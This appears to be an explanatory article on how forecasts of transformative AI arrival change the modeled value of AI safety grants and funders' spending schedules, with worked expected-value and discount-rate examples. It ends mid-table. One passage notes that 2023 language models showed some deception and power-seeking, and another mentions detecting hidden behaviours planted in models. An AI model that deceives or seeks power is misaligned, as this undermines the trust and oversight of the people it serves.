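# How AI timeline assumptions change the modeled value of AI safety grants

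## How an arrival date enters a grant's estimated value

AI safety grants fund technical research, policy work, training and new organisations, in the hope of lowering the chance that advanced AI does great harm. Most of the harm funders worry about would come from systems that nobody has built yet. The turning point is often called transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. People in the field call a forecast of its arrival a timeline. A careful forecaster gives a timeline distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible arrival date, rather than a single year.

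A grant value model estimates how much good a funder can expect per dollar. The inputs are mostly judgement, since nobody can measure how much a paper on monitoring AI systems lowered the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened. Some modellers therefore avoid absolute units. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, only compares kinds of risk-reduction work with one another, so the units cancel. This is enough for choosing between two grants, but the comparison still depends on dates, because even a high-quality result does little good if it comes into use too late.

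The arrival date affects a grant's estimated value because it changes whether the result is ready in time, how much a ready result is worth if AI arrives then, and how many other people will have worked on the problem by that date.

### Readiness, worth and crowding

Whether a result is ready depends on the grant's maturity lag, the time from paying the grant to someone using the results. The lag is usually longer than the project. A two-year research grant may need six months of hiring first, and afterwards an AI company has to notice the result, test it and build it into its systems. Lags also vary widely between kinds of work. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that its writers call rough, gives examples. Outreach to high-school and college students looks much less valuable if AI research is fully automated by 2027 than if that happens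 in 2035 or 2045. Support for state-office candidates is also worth more if the date is later, since politicians need time to rise from junior to influential offices. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are worth most if the date is early.

Work that is ready is still worth more in some scenarios than in others. For example, a plan for handling a sudden jump in AI capabilities is more valuable if the jump comes before governments have had time to write their own. Forethought uses "leverage" to mean a strategy's expected impact if a given timeline scenario is true, before that impact is multiplied by the scenario's probability.

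Crowding usually favours early scenarios. Cotton-Barratt assumed that when people have very little idea how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work on it. If that chance is k × log(x), where x is the total work and k is a constant, one more unit of work adds about k/x, so ten times as much total work makes each additional unit worth a tenth as much. If AI arrives early, fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, so each finished piece of work counts for more. An early date therefore makes a grant less likely to deliver anything but raises the value of whatever it does deliver. Which effect is larger depends mostly on the maturity lag.

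### The general form

All of this fits into one line:

V = Σ p(T) × R(T) × W(T), summed over the possible arrival dates T

Here p(T) is the probability that AI arrives at T, R(T) is the chance that the result is in use before T, and W(T) is the value of ready work if AI arrives at T, including the effect of crowding. The product R(T) × W(T) is the grant's leverage in that scenario, and V is the probability-weighted average of leverage across all scenarios. Dividing V by the grant's cost gives the benefit per dollar.

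The probabilities need not add up to one, because AI may not arrive at all in the period under study. Cotton-Barratt left that case out, reasoning that current work probably matters less there. Leaving it out doesn't distort a comparison between two grants that would both be useless without AI, but it inflates the value of either one relative to, say, a grant for malaria nets.

Some models discount the value of research by a constant percentage for each year of delay instead of listing arrival dates. This is simpler, but it hides the step that most affects the estimate in the following example.

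### One grant, two forecasts

Take a project whose results are usable after six years. They are worth 100 if they are ready in time and 0 if they are not. Suppose AI arrives in 2, 8 or 18 years, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The project misses the two-year scenario and makes the other two:

V = 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.3 × 100 = 70

Now let the forecaster become more worried about early arrival and change the probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

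V = 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.1 × 100 = 40

Nothing about the project has changed, and it has lost 43% of its value.

Many people think only of the median arrival date. In the first forecast the median is 8 years, so the project is ready two years early and looks worth the full 100. In the second the median is 2 years, so the project looks worthless. Using the mean is no better, because it also falls after the six-year mark in the first forecast, at 9.2 years, and before it in the second, at 5.4 years.

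The project's value depends only on the probability that AI arrives more than six years from now, which is 0.7 in the first forecast and 0.4 in the second. The median shows only whether that probability is above or below one half. If a forecaster lowered it from 51% to 49%, the project's expected value would barely change, but a funder who relied on the median would cut the grant's value from 100 to 0. Under the second forecast, that funder would reject the project for a quick one worth 20 and give up half the expected benefit.

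Small changes to the example show what the other terms do.

| Version of the project | Value with probabilities 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | Value with probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable after six years, worth 100 | 70 | 40 |
| The same, going by the median date only | 100 | 0 |
| Usable after six or ten years, equally likely | 50 | 25 |
| Usable after six years, worth only 50 if AI arrives in 18 years because others will have done similar work | 55 | 35 |
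| Usable after one year, worth 50 at any date | 50 | 50 |

Uncertainty about the lag lowers the project's value under both forecasts, because if the project takes ten years, it also misses the eight-year scenario. With crowding in the late scenario, the project loses 36% of its value under the worse forecast instead of 43%, because crowding makes the later years it can no longer count on less valuable. The quick project, which is half as good as the slow one when both are ready, is worth less than the slow one under the first forecast and more under the second. The ranking reverses when the chance of having more than six years falls below one half.

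If extra money could bring the six-year project into use within two years, the project would be worth 100 under either forecast. Its value would rise by 30 under the first forecast and 60 under the second, so a funder who accepts the second should be willing to pay twice as much to speed it up.

### What forecasters expected at the end of 2026

The two invented forecasts are closer together than the real ones. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published an update that changed its dates only slightly. The update focused on a milestone the group calls the Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gave this a 60% chance by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*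 (2026) records that another, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved his median for the same milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The group then moved its dates earlier. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Eli Lifland's own median for the Superhuman AI Researcher had been about 2030. A grant made in August 2026 with a maturity lag of three years would mature in August 2029, some months before his old median but about two years after the date in the new forecast.

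The main cause of the shift was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's Claude models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times. Under the most aggressive settings of their earlier model, the chance of seeing a speedup that large by November had been below 4%.

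The new dates are tentative, partly because outsiders cannot check the central estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The forecasters also wrote quickly and warned that their modelling may contain errors. Their extrapolations put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028, but most of them use data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears.

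Other close observers of the subject read the evidence differently. The commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at less than half, but not far less. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than such forecasts imply, and that the gap widened between June and October. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a consensus, even among people who fear an AI takeover, that the most extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

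The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports far later dates, from a panel surveyed between 20 April and 11 May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, gave a median of 2047.

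These answers are half a year older than METR's report, and the panel's dates may have been too late even when given. The same survey asked how long a software task, in human working time, AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, but METR had already estimated 3 hours and 6 minutes for one model before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, while leaders of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic. An 18-month record is weak evidence about 2050, but it is a reason not to treat the panel's dates as the safe default.

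Metaculus, a public forecasting website, falls in between. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Both dates were two years later than they had been a year before, whereas the AI Futures Project soon moved its forecast earlier.

| Forecast | Date | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
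| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, in 80,000 Hours | February 2026 | AGI under four conditions, which include robotics | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039 and 50% by 2050 |

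Each row of the table forecasts a different event, so the four forecasts are not directly comparable. The Metaculus definition includes physical skills, where AI lags. The panel's definition adds limits on cost and requires a product on the market. But definitions cannot account for the whole gap between the forecasts. Beating the top experts takes more ability than beating a professional at the 90th percentile, yet the AI Futures Project expects it much sooner.

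### Which event sets the deadline

Zvi lists several events that people may mean by a timeline, including an AI system gaining particular capabilities, a visible effect on the physical world, AI taking over AI research, and a point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. The right event for valuing a grant is the one after which its results stop being useful, which may come well before AGI. For example, a company needs methods of checking the work of automated AI researchers when it hands its research over to AI, and the AGI that the panel forecasts may still be years away then. Research on how governments should use advanced AI could stay useful for longer. Forethought dates its scenarios by fully automated AI research for all the strategies it compares, which suits a grant for checking methods better than one for research on government use.

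Real forecasts can be used to value the six-year project, assuming the money goes out at the end of 2026 and the results are in use at the end of 2032. If the deadline is AI that beats top experts, the chances Lifland and colleagues give for its arrival in 2027 alone cap the project's value at between 35 and 65, and the chances for the next five years can only lower it. The Metaculus forecast gives a value of about 50. The expert panel's answers give between 60 and 80, because the panel puts the chance of AGI this century at 80%, with at most a quarter of that before 2033, and the remaining 20% adds no value. On the AI Futures Project's numbers, even a project that is usable after one year would have a 35–65% chance of missing the deadline.

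Lifland and colleagues also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown in those numbers, so a funder has to adjust them for the possibility of one. Suppose a funder thinks AI has an 80% chance of arriving within six years at full speed, a 30% chance if governments or companies hold it back, and that there is a 25% chance of such a slowdown. The overall chance of arrival within six years is then 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 67.5%. This makes the six-year project worth about 33, compared with 20 under the full-speed forecast alone.

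## A yearly discount on research: the Center for AI Safety's model

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, commissioned models that compare the cost-effectiveness of programs that try to bring more people into AI safety research. The models, published in July 2023, use a constant yearly discount instead of a list of AI arrival dates. By default, a year of research that starts next year counts for 20% less than one that starts today, a percentage the modellers call the research discount rate.

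The Center for AI Safety measures benefit in quality-adjusted research years. One unit is a year of full-time work, done today, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems hard to fool with doctored inputs). *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) sets out the calculation for students. The model covers 60 years for each participant and multiplies seven quantities at every point: hours of research, the value of the person's job relative to a scientist's, ability, the relevance of the topic, productivity, the discount for time, and the chance that the person still works in AI. It adds up the products, subtracts what the person would have done without the program, and divides the total for all participants by the program's cost.

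### How 20% a year adds up

At this rate, research three years away is worth about half as much as research today. Research eight years away, roughly when a student now entering the third year of college would finish a PhD, is worth 0.17 times as much (0.8^8). One research year today is therefore worth about six that begin in eight years (1/0.8^8 = 5.96). Someone who thinks research gains 20% in value each year would value a research year today at only 0.23 of one eight years away (1/1.2^8). The two views differ by a factor of 26 on the relative value of the later year.

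The modellers' introductory example shows how the discount affects a whole career. Ten undergraduates join a $200,000 program. Each graduates in two years, has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, works until year 60 and would otherwise have done nothing relevant to safety. With no discount, 58 years of work at 2% is 1.16 research years per student, or 58 per million dollars. A 20% yearly discount reduces the 58 career years to 2.9, so the program's result also falls from 58 to 2.9 research years per million dollars.

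The real programs fell by similar factors when the modellers adjusted them for time.

| Program | Research years per $1 million before adjusting for time | After | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day program for high-school students | 340 | 4.7 | about 70 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | 1,000 | 19 | about 50 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | 18,000 | 340 | about 50 |
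| Student group at a top university, including PhD students | 2,800 | 140 | about 20 |
| Prize contest for professionals on detecting hidden behaviours planted in AI models | 5,500 | 390 | about 14 |
| Workshop at a machine learning conference | 47,000 | 3,300 | about 14 |
| Social event at the same conference | 394,000 | 29,000 | about 14 |

The discount doesn't explain all of the fall, because this step also accounts for lower productivity early in a career and for people leaving AI. But the size of the fall does follow participants' ages. It is largest for high-school students, who start research last, while professionals can change what they work on immediately.

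### Students against professionals

A higher discount rate favours the programs for professionals, but it never changes how they rank against each other, because they all affect research from the start. Among the student programs, the student group ties for last at very low rates and comes first at very high rates, which the modellers say might correspond to very short timelines. High rates favour the student group because its PhD students will produce research soon.

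At a 20% yearly discount rate, the prize contest scores only slightly higher than the undergraduate stipends, 390 to 340, so a slightly lower rate would probably reverse their order. The modellers also report that the stipends become the best program at very low rates. This probably means rates below zero, where research is worth more the later it happens, because the conference social scored about 22 times as high as the stipends with no discount.

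The model's assumptions about which research topics matter are more uncertain than its discount rate. Switching between two plausible views of which topics matter can change a student program's estimated benefit a thousandfold. The modellers describe most of their assumptions as first guesses, drawn from practitioners and the Center's staff.

### What the 20% stands for

The modellers justify the discount rate mainly by the growth of research fields, rather than by a forecast of when AI will arrive. New topics in machine learning often grow exponentially at first, so a good researcher who joins a field of three people can influence its direction much more than one who joins a field of 300. Their example is mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. They think that if it had started one year earlier, it might now have 20% more researchers. They consider 30%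 plausible too, and mention shorter timelines only in passing, as another reason for a higher rate.

Crowding alone would not justify this discount. Under the logarithmic rule that Cotton-Barratt used, value depends on the total work done before AI arrives. If AI arrives in 2035, a study finished in 2027 adds as much to that total as the same study finished in 2030. The earlier study is worth more only if it attracts other researchers or sends them in a better direction. The interpretability example, if taken literally, also gives a discount of 17% rather than 20%, because if a year's head start makes the field 1.2 times as large, the later start is worth 1/1.2 as much.

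Fast early growth doesn't last 60 years either. If the undergraduates' field stopped growing after ten years and research lost no further value from then on, their 58 career years would be worth 7.8 research years today instead of 2.9, even with the same discount in the first ten years. Programs for the youngest participants would gain the most.

The main objection is that the best safety research may need more advanced AI models and better concepts, which only later researchers will have. The modellers reply that AGI will probably come from deep learning, particularly large language models, so researchers can already study small versions of the problems. For example, language models in 2023 showed some forms of deception and power-seeking, and tests for dangerous capabilities should carry over to new designs. The modellers partly agree with the objection, because they expected research on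 power-seeking to become more relevant once people had turned language models into agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

Such agents came into wide use within three years. The AI Futures Project notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026. Waiting therefore had a real benefit for research on agents, and a single discount rate for all topics leaves that benefit out. If better models make work on a topic 10% more useful each year while its influence falls by 20%, the net discount is 12% (0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88). If they make it 25% more useful each year, there is no net discount.

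### A rate based on timelines

A forecast of when AI will arrive can produce a discount of the same form. Suppose that each year, if AI has not yet arrived, it has a fixed chance h of arriving (the arrival hazard). A project whose results come into use after n years, and are worthless if AI arrives first, keeps (1 − h)^n of its value. Because the hazard is constant, the yearly discount rate equals h.

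| Arrival hazard | Median wait for AI | Value kept by a one-year project | By a six-year project | By an eight-year project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 6.6 years | 90% | 53% | 43% |
| 20% a year | 3.1 years | 80% | 26% | 17% |
| 30% a year | 1.9 years | 70% | 12% | 6% |

If the Center's 20% yearly discount represented the yearly chance that AI arrives, it would have implied, in July 2023, a 50% chance of arrival by August 2026. Nothing in the modellers' argument supports that forecast.

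The two kinds of discount can also call for different responses when they give the same expected value. At a 20% yearly hazard, a six-year project worth 100 has a 26% chance of delivering its full value and a 74% chance of delivering nothing. If three years pass without AI, its chance of finishing in time rises to 51%. A project that loses 74% of its value because its field has grown recovers none of that value when three years pass without AI. A funder can reduce the loss from AI arriving early by paying for faster work, and the loss from field growth by choosing a younger field.

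The Center's models discount research up to the date it is done, but the risk that AI arrives first lasts until the research is used. In the Center's example of funding a strong scientist for one year, the discount removes only about a tenth of the value, because the work is on average six months away. If the results needed another two years to come into use, a 20% yearly chance of AI arriving would remove 43%.

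Discount rates based on timelines can also change quickly. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt raised his chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. If that chance is spread evenly over the remaining 2.7 years, it rises from 6% to about 12% a year. If the new rate continued, a six-year project would keep about 45% of its value, compared with 70% at the old rate. Greenblatt called his guesses unstable, so a funder who used them in a model would have to expect more changes of this size.

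### Why the rate does not stay constant

We can convert the forecasts from the previous section into average yearly chances by finding the constant hazard that would take a forecaster's probability from one stated value to the next.

| Forecast | Period | Average yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Halstead, Automated Coder | August 2026 to January 2030 | 24% |
| | January 2030 to January 2035 | 13% |
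| Metaculus, AGI | 2026 to 2029 | 9% |
| | 2029 to 2033 | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, AGI | 2026 to 2039 | 1.7% |
| | 2039 to 2050 | 2.6% |
| | 2050 to 2065 | 2.7% |
| | 2065 to 2100 | 2.0% |

Only the Metaculus forecast is close to a constant yearly rate, and it covers just seven years. In Halstead's forecast, the yearly chance falls by almost half after 2030. A funder who used 24% for every year would value an eight-year project at 12 out of 100, while Halstead's probabilities give about 21.

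One reason for a rise and fall is that AI progress depends on inputs that cannot keep growing this fast. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* argues that investment and the research workforce will start to hit limits around 2030, so either AGI arrives by about then or progress slows a lot. The AI Futures Project likewise gives slower growth in computing power and labour as a reason its forecasts have a long tail of late dates.

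The rate can also fall because forecasters learn from each year that passes without AGI. In Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of producing AGI. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that every year without AGI is then some evidence that the chance is low. After a hundred years without AGI, a forecaster who started at 1 in 100 might lower that estimate to 1 in 200 if they were very unsure of it, but only to 1 in 110 if they were more confident.

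Davidson also tried a version in which a trial is a 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system. If that computing power grows fourfold in a year, the year contains about 139 trials, but if growth slows to 50%, it contains about 41. The yearly chance of AGI therefore rises and falls with investment. Switching from calendar years to computing power raised his central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4% to 15%. Both estimates date from 2021 and are far below most of the 2026 forecasts.

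Uncertainty about the hazard lowers the effective discount rate over longer periods, even if the true hazard never changes. Suppose a funder thinks yearly hazards of 10% and 30% are equally likely. A six-year project keeps 53% of its value in the first case and 12% in the second, for an average of 32%. If the hazard were known to be 20%, the project would keep only 26%. If AI still hasn't arrived after six years, the lower hazard has become much more likely, and the funder's estimate for the seventh year is about 14%.

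Economists know this result from long-lived public projects. *How Should Benefits and Costs Be Discounted in an Intergenerational Context?* derives a declining rate from uncertainty about which discount rate will persist. The UK and France already use declining rates, according to Cropper, Freeman and colleagues in *Declining Discount Rates*. *GiveWell misuses discount rates* applies the same reasoning to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that used a single rate of 4% for deworming programs. The correct method is to calculate a project's value at each possible rate and then average those values, because averaging the rates first undervalues slow projects.

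### Counting urgency twice

A funder who combines a yearly discount with a timeline distribution needs to know whether the discount already includes the chance that AI arrives before the project finishes. If the 20% discount covers only lost influence, and AI has a separate 10% chance of arriving each year, the funder should apply both, and the six-year project keeps 14% of its value (0.8^6 × 0.9^6). If the funder instead reached 20% by combining a 10% yearly chance of AI arriving with an 11% yearly loss of influence, the project should keep 26% (0.8^6). Multiplying again by the chance that the project finishes in time would wrongly cut that almost in half.

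It is easy to make this mistake with the Center's rate, because the modellers base their 20% on field growth and then list short timelines as a reason to go higher. A funder who moves to 30% for that reason has already discounted slow projects for the risk of missing the deadline, so a separate adjustment would count that risk twice. A funder can also count crowding twice, by marking down late scenarios for it and then discounting later research because the field is growing.

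Tristan Cook separates the two in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions*, which deals with global health and animal welfare. He points out that a chance of early AGI acts as a discount on projects whose benefits arrive slowly, such as education, compared with pain relief that works immediately. His model has one input for the AGI timeline and another for all other reasons to discount, including other existential risks and the loss of good opportunities over time. In one example, he combines a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 with a separate 3% discount. Cook and Guillaume Corlouer take a similar approach in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, where the discount rate covers only existential risks other than AI.

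### Stopping the count at the arrival date

A simpler method counts all work before a chosen arrival date in full and ignores everything after it. A freshman at the University of Pennsylvania used this cut-off in a 2026 calculator for the value of a career in AI safety. If the student graduates in May 2029 and AGI arrives around 2033, the career lasts 3.6 years. The student counts the first two years at 30% of an average researcher's output and the next two at 70%, which gives 1.7 years of average output. If AGI arrives around 2040 instead, the total is about seven years of average output.

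The cut-off has the same weakness as the median-date method, since it reduces a range of possible dates to one. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year from spring 2026, given that it hasn't already arrived, the median arrival date is late 2032, close to the student's date. Averaging over the possible dates, with output at 80% from the fifth year and a career of up to 40 years, gives about 4.7 years of average output, almost three times the calculator's answer. The average is higher even though it includes the 27% chance that AGI arrives before graduation and the career produces nothing, because the cut-off leaves out the decades of work that remain possible if AGI comes late.

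## Spending schedules and the value of a dollar granted now

A yearly discount accounts for how much value a grant loses by waiting, but not for what the money could earn in the meantime. Unspent money can grow and pay for more work later, as long as AI has not arrived by then. A funder who grants a dollar today gives up whatever it could buy in later years, so valuing that dollar requires some view of how fast to spend the whole fund.

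### A simple model with a 5% ceiling

Michael Dickens (2021), in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, built a small model of this choice. One funder controls all the money for AI safety and decides once a decade how much to spend on research and how much to keep invested. AGI arrives at some unknown date. If the funder hasn't paid for enough research by then, everyone dies. Otherwise, humanity survives and the funder can spend whatever is left on other good things.

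Nobody knows how much research is enough, so the model uses probability distributions for both the amount needed and AGI's arrival date. Both distributions are log-normal, which gives them a long tail, so someone whose median is 30 years may still think that AGI could take 300. Spending early makes it more likely that the research is done if AGI comes soon, but spending late pays for more research in total and leaves more money for afterwards.

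| Median arrival of AGI | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| In 10 years | 5% of capital a year for the first decade, then 1–2% if AGI has not arrived |
| Around 2050 | At most 3% a year |
| In 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

The best spending rate is higher when timelines are shorter, but even with a median of ten years to AGI it never exceeds 5% a year. Spending generally rises to about 3% a year once the median date for AGI is within a few decades, and falls again if that date passes without AGI.

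The ceiling depends heavily on how the model values leftover money. After AGI, the funder gets a benefit equal to the logarithm of the remaining capital. In an earlier draft, Dickens gave leftover money no value, and the best schedule spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes the whole fund. Dickens prefers the later version because a funder who can buy only safety research will obviously buy a lot of it. This is reasonable for a philanthropist with several causes, but the earlier draft better fits a funder whose money is reserved for AI safety.

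The ceiling also depends on the unit used to measure money, though the choice of unit should make no difference. The model gives extinction a value of zero and survival a value equal to the natural logarithm of the money left. If 1,000 units are left, losing half of them reduces the value of surviving by 10% (0.69/6.9). If the unit is a million times smaller, the same loss reduces it by only 3% (0.69/20.7), so the funder should spend faster. The direction of the result is therefore more trustworthy than the 5% figure.

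The best spending schedule can depend as much on how fast the resource grows as on when AGI arrives. In reply to a reader, Dickens modelled labour instead of money. With a 20% yearly return on recruiting people into the field, 1% of the necessary labour available at the start and a median AGI date of 2050, the best plan was to only recruit until 2050.

### Research, influence and a growing fund

The model that Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built for *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* has more moving parts. It also has a single funder, who divides spending between two things. Research means technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. Influence means control over how other people develop AGI, through personal connections or legislation, for example. With Cook's default values, the money M, the stock of research R and the stock of influence I change as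 follows:

change in M = r × M − x − y

change in R = x^0.3 − 0.03 × R

change in I = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I

Here x and y are yearly spending on research and influence. Their exponents are below one, so returns diminish. Doubling a year's research spending adds only 23% more research (2^0.3 = 1.23), and doubling influence spending adds 15% more influence. Research loses about 3% of its value each year as it goes out of date. Influence loses half its value in 2.8 years, because the companies where the funder has contacts may fall behind. Existing influence makes more of it easier to get, but competition, represented by c, makes it harder. Cook guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy 2% as much. The growth rate r starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%.

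Research and influence together make up preparedness, and each can partly replace the other. The chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve: the first work changes little, then there is a steep stretch, and after that more work adds little again. The funder picks the schedule with the highest value of

U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

where p(t) is the timeline distribution and Q(t) is the chance of success if AGI arrives at time t. The last factor is a 2% discount for other catastrophes. Apart from that discount, this is the same probability-weighted average as for a single grant, applied to a whole spending plan.

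Cook and Corlouer also modeled a late warning, or "fire alarm", after which the funder knows the arrival date and can quickly spend part of the remaining money. The objective U rose by 36% with a six-month warning in which the funder spends 10% of that money, and by 56% with a one-year warning in which the funder spends 20%. The warning's effect on earlier spending is unclear. In the main results, the warning increases earlier spending, which surprised Cook and Corlouer, but Cook's later addition to the article assumes a decrease.

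The results that assume a warning also contain a units error. Research spending has an exponent of 0.3 before the warning and 0.05 after it, so counting money in thousands of dollars instead of millions makes spending before the warning look 5.6 times as productive relative to spending after it. The main results are unaffected because they assume no warning.

### How the best rate varies with timelines

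Cook and Corlouer ran nine cases. "Easy" means a 25% chance that AGI would have gone well if it had arrived in 2022, "medium" means 10% and "hard" means 4%. Each cell gives the best average spending rate for 2022–2030, as a share of capital per year, followed by the gain in U over spending a constant 4% a year.

| Median AGI date | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | about 25%, gain 38% | about 30%, gain 39% | about 35%, gain 12% |
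| 2040 | about 18%, gain 18% | about 12%, gain 15% | about 8%, gain 6% |
| 2050 | about 15%, gain 12% | about 10%, gain 12% | 5–6.5%, gain 2% |

The modellers estimated that funders at the time were spending at most 3% a year, so the model's best spending rate was higher in every case. The article's summary gives a gain of 15–50% over a projection of that spending, which is higher than most of the figures in the table. The gain is usually 5–15% when compared with spending only the fund's yearly growth.

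Timelines matter most when safety is hard. If timelines are long, a funder facing a hard problem does best to save until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the S-curve. If timelines are short, there is no time to save, and the best spending rate is more than four times as high. Fast spending can be right even with a 2050 median if research cannot replace influence and influence either fades quickly or soon becomes expensive.

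The 35% figure is the least reliable. The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook spent at least five minutes on each of his guesses, "sometimes no more". A month after publication, he replaced nearly all of the single guesses with probability distributions. With these distributions, the best constant rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates are not far above Dickens's ceiling.

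The estimate of the fund was out of date within weeks, when Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. His fortune made up $17 billion of the $32.3 billion the estimate drew on, which was the wealth of donors in effective altruism, the movement behind much AI safety funding. Excluding his fortune, the same calculation gives past growth of 6–7% a year instead of about 20%. Slower growth and a smaller fund both lower the best spending rate in the model, although in the low-growth runs that rate still exceeded what funders were spending.

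### Peak spending after the most likely date

Cook and Corlouer checked their conclusion with a second model, in which the funder's resource is capacity, meaning money, people, skills and trust combined. Capacity grows by 40% a year at first and later by 20%. The funder can let it grow or spend it on work that helps immediately but loses about 40% of its value each year, such as building safety measures into current systems. In all nine cases, this spending peaked after the most likely arrival date of AGI.

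The modellers argue that waiting is worthwhile, even past the time of greatest danger, as long as capacity grows faster than the chance of AGI arriving falls. If capacity grows by 20% in a year and the chance of AGI arriving in a given year falls by 5%, the extra capacity outweighs the lost probability. This is their reply to the apparent objection that a funder following the model would hold back until the greatest danger had passed.

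The shape of the forecast also makes the result less strange. In the case with a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 and 75% by 2060, the log-normal curve peaks around 2027, thirteen years before the median, when the chance that AGI has already arrived is only about 13%. Most of the danger still lies ahead at that point, so saving beyond it is reasonable.

A log-normal forecast is still weak at the start of the curve, where it begins at zero and gives very little probability to the first year or two. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that putting some weight on the next few years would raise initial spending. This mattered little in 2022, but it may change the whole schedule for a funder who shares the AI Futures Project's forecast of November 2026.

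### What a better forecast is worth

Cook later used the main model to estimate how much a funder gains by correcting a mistaken forecast. He compared a short forecast (median 2027) with a medium one (median 2039). If the short forecast is right, switching from the best schedule for the medium forecast to the best one for the short forecast raises U by 20%, from 0.178 to 0.213. If the medium forecast is right, the opposite switch raises U by 35%, from 0.127 to 0.172.

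Cook's summary reverses these gains, giving 40% for a funder who wrongly expected late AGI and 20% for one who wrongly expected early AGI. This conflicts with the worked numbers and with his remark that the greatest gains go to funders who are highly confident in short timelines and mistaken. Overspending early does more harm than underspending in this model because money already spent can no longer grow.

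If a funder's confidence in the short forecast changes by less than ten percentage points, the new best schedule is barely better than the old one, so the funder needn't rewrite the yearly budget after every forecast update. Single grants can be more sensitive to these changes, especially slow ones like the six-year project in the first example, because they have a fixed deadline that a yearly budget lacks.

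### The bar for a single grant

Neither model estimates the value of a single grant, but a rule for doing so follows from the same trade-off. This derivation is new and was not published by Dickens or by Cook and Corlouer.

Suppose a funder can make a grant now or keep the money for a year. Money that the funder keeps grows by a factor of 1 + r. With probability h, AI arrives during the year and the money comes too late. Otherwise it buys what the funder's last dollar will buy next year, worth v₁ per dollar. The grant deserves the money now if its own value per dollar, v₀, is high enough:

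v₀ > (1 − h) × (1 + r) × v₁

With a 7% return, the bar is 0.96 × v₁ at a 10% arrival hazard and 0.75 × v₁ at a 30% hazard. If waiting several years would be better still, the funder should compare the grant with granting in the best of those years.

So far, a higher hazard has always lowered the bar. But v₀ and v₁ also include each grant's own risk of missing the deadline, which grows with the maturity lag. The next table separates the two effects, again with a 7% return. It shows how good a grant made now must be, compared with a one-year grant made next year, if both were certain to be in use before AI arrives.

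| Arrival hazard | Grant usable after one year | Grant usable after six years |
|---|---|---|
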